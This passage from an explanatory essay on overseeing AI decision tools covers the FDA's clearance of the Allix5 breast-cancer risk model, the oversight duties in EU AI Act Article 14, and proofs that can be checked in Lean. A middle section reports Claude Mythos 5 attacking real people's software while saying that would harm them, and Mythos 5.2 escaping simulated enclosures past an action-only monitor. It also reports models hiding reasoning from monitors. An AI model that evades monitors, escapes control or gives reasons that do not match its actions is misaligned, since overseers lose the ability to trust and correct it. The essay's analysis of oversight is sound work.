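The advantage of weighing the expert's opinion against the policy's depends on the two making independent mistakes. If the policy learned from experts' labels, both may be wrong about the same patients, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An expert who disagrees at random, as many of the judges seemed to, gives no reason to doubt the policy. The expert's opinion is most useful when it is based on evidence the policy ignored and the expert has a record of using that evidence well.

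Keren's view also suits overseers poorly. A patient may reasonably stop taking precautions against a trusted doctor's mistakes, but an overseer's job is mostly to take such precautions.

### What US regulators asked of a tool that uses only mammograms

On 30 May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Allix5, software that the company Clairity sells as Clairity Breast. It estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Most traditional risk models rely heavily on factors such as age and family history, according to Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025). Allix5 receives neither of these, and its required inputs are the four standard images from a screening mammogram, according to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5*.

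The FDA did not require Clairity to identify what in the image indicates risk. For this type of device, it requires a technical description of the algorithm and its inputs and outputs, and these kinds of evidence:

- results on patients who represent the intended users and supplied no training data
- agreement between predicted and observed risk across the whole range of predictions
- separate results for each site, type of machine and relevant group of patients
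- similar results when the equipment or the patient's position changes
- a plan for monitoring performance after the product goes on sale

Clairity trained the model on mammograms from 22 clinical sites and tested it on 77,511 mammograms from five others. The model's AUC was 0.70. The company had to show that it was above 0.64, a goal the FDA based on the performance of traditional risk models.

Part of that score came from cancers that were already present, which Allix5 isn't meant to detect. In 439 of the study's 1,723 cancers, about a quarter, the radiologist had flagged the same mammogram and a biopsy confirmed cancer within 90 days. Without these cases, the AUC was 0.66. The decision summary gives several reasons for this second analysis, including that the score's likely benefits and harms are greater for women who don't have cancer at the time.

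| Group | AUC, all patients | AUC without current cancers | Acceptable agreement with observed risk shown without current cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.70 | 0.66 | Yes |
| White patients | 0.73 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Black patients | 0.67 | 0.63 | No |
| Asian patients | 0.72 | 0.69 | No |
| Under 50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | No |
| 50 to 64 | 0.69 | 0.65 | No |
| 65 and over | 0.68 | 0.64 | No |
| Patients with breast implants | 0.73 | 0.63 | No |

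A "no" in the last column means only that the study did not demonstrate agreement. The FDA notes that some groups were small and that testing many groups makes a chance failure more likely. Still, the study included 28,761 mammograms from Black patients without current cancer, and their AUC was below the goal.

The network might estimate a woman's age from her breast tissue and base its prediction mostly on that. If so, its AUC should drop sharply among women of similar age. It drops only slightly, so the network seems to use something else in the images as well. But the age groups are wide, so age differences within each group may still account for some of its accuracy.

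Among women without current cancer, the tenth with the highest scores had an average predicted risk of 8.65%, but only 5.73% of them developed cancer. In the tenth with the lowest scores, 0.64% did. According to Innolitics' copy of the summary, the FDA accepted the overestimate because US guidelines typically recommend extra screening or preventive measures when the five-year risk exceeds a level such as 1.7% or 3%, so the women with the highest scores would qualify either way. The product carries a warning about scores above 5%.

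The threshold formula explains this tolerance. Recommending extra screening at a 1.7% risk is reasonable if an unnecessary scan does about one fifty-eighth as much harm as a necessary one does good. When a mistake does so little harm, a modest predictor can be useful. The more serious mistake is for a woman to skip ordinary screening because of a low score, which the FDA lists as a risk.

None of this shows that age and family history are unnecessary. Clairity did not have to compare Allix5 with a traditional model on the same women, or test whether adding those inputs would improve Allix5. The FDA requires a warning that users should consider other clinical information. The study also used old records, so it can't show whether women who receive a score live longer. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that the tool is already in use at Beth Israel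 Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The FDA also lists overreliance as a risk and uses labelling and monitoring to reduce it. The experiment with warnings suggests that labels may do little to prevent overreliance while a doctor is looking at the score. Radiologists are supposed to finish interpreting the mammogram before anyone considers the score, which is a better protection because the score can't change what they see in the image.

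### What European law asks of the overseer

The FDA's order mainly regulates the product, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act also covers the person using it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, and ignore, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

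Article 14 doesn't require an explanation of every output, so an overseer could satisfy it while using a policy that nobody fully understands. But being able to override a policy helps only if people do it at the right times. The doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues could have ignored the labels at any time.

The Act's original timetable applied these duties to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Article 14 therefore does not yet apply to medical devices under either timetable.

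### Why a model's stated reasons are weaker evidence than they were

Overseers can easily get a language model to write out reasons for its decisions, but those reasons have never been fully reliable, as the descriptions of missing X-rays showed. They are also becoming less informative about the most capable models.

The UK AI Security Institute tests such models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One is models' need to write down their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit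 was problems that would take about six minutes. Such a model could also make a medical or financial decision without writing down its reasons.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it without being told to.

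In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to keep getting harder as models improve. Models that are better at predicting text, and some with changed designs, can reason more without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

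A model's reasons can also be bad. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so an overseer who relied on that answer would have expected it not to attack.

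Overseers can instead watch what a model does, but that has become harder too. According to 凤凰网科技, when Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest simulated enclosures, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that could see only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The tested version had its safeguards switched off.

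A stated reason is still useful if someone can check it. "White is better because Black's pawn is on h6" is useful no matter who wrote it, because a chess player can move the pawn back and see what changes.

### Answers that people can check without trusting the system

In some fields, people can check an answer without knowing how the system found it. Multiplying two large $n \times n$ matrices takes roughly $n^\omega$ arithmetic operations by the best possible method. Mathematicians have spent decades trying to determine $\omega$, and many expect it to be 2. If an AI system produced a proof that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, they could check the proof step by step.

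Such a proof needs two parts. The first shows that a particular method achieves 9/4, which people can check by working through the method. The second shows that no method can do better. Examples can't establish the second part, because a method nobody has tried might be faster. If someone writes the proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules, nobody has to trust the AI system on any step.

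Experts who had expected 2 would then have no reason to weigh their expectation against the system's record. The probability that the answer is right would depend on the proof and the checker, not on how often the system is right about other things. This would hold even if the system had made thousands of failed attempts first.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but if someone had defined the exponent wrongly, Lean would confirm a theorem about something else. A mathematician can check this by reading the definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

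Doctors can make similar checks only for parts of their work. A radiologist can look for a fracture that a model has reported, and a laboratory can test whether a proposed drug binds. But if a model gives a woman a 3% risk of cancer within five years, no one can check that number on the day she receives it, and even after five years her own outcome won't show whether it was right. For predictions like that, the overseer has to rely on the policy's record with other patients.
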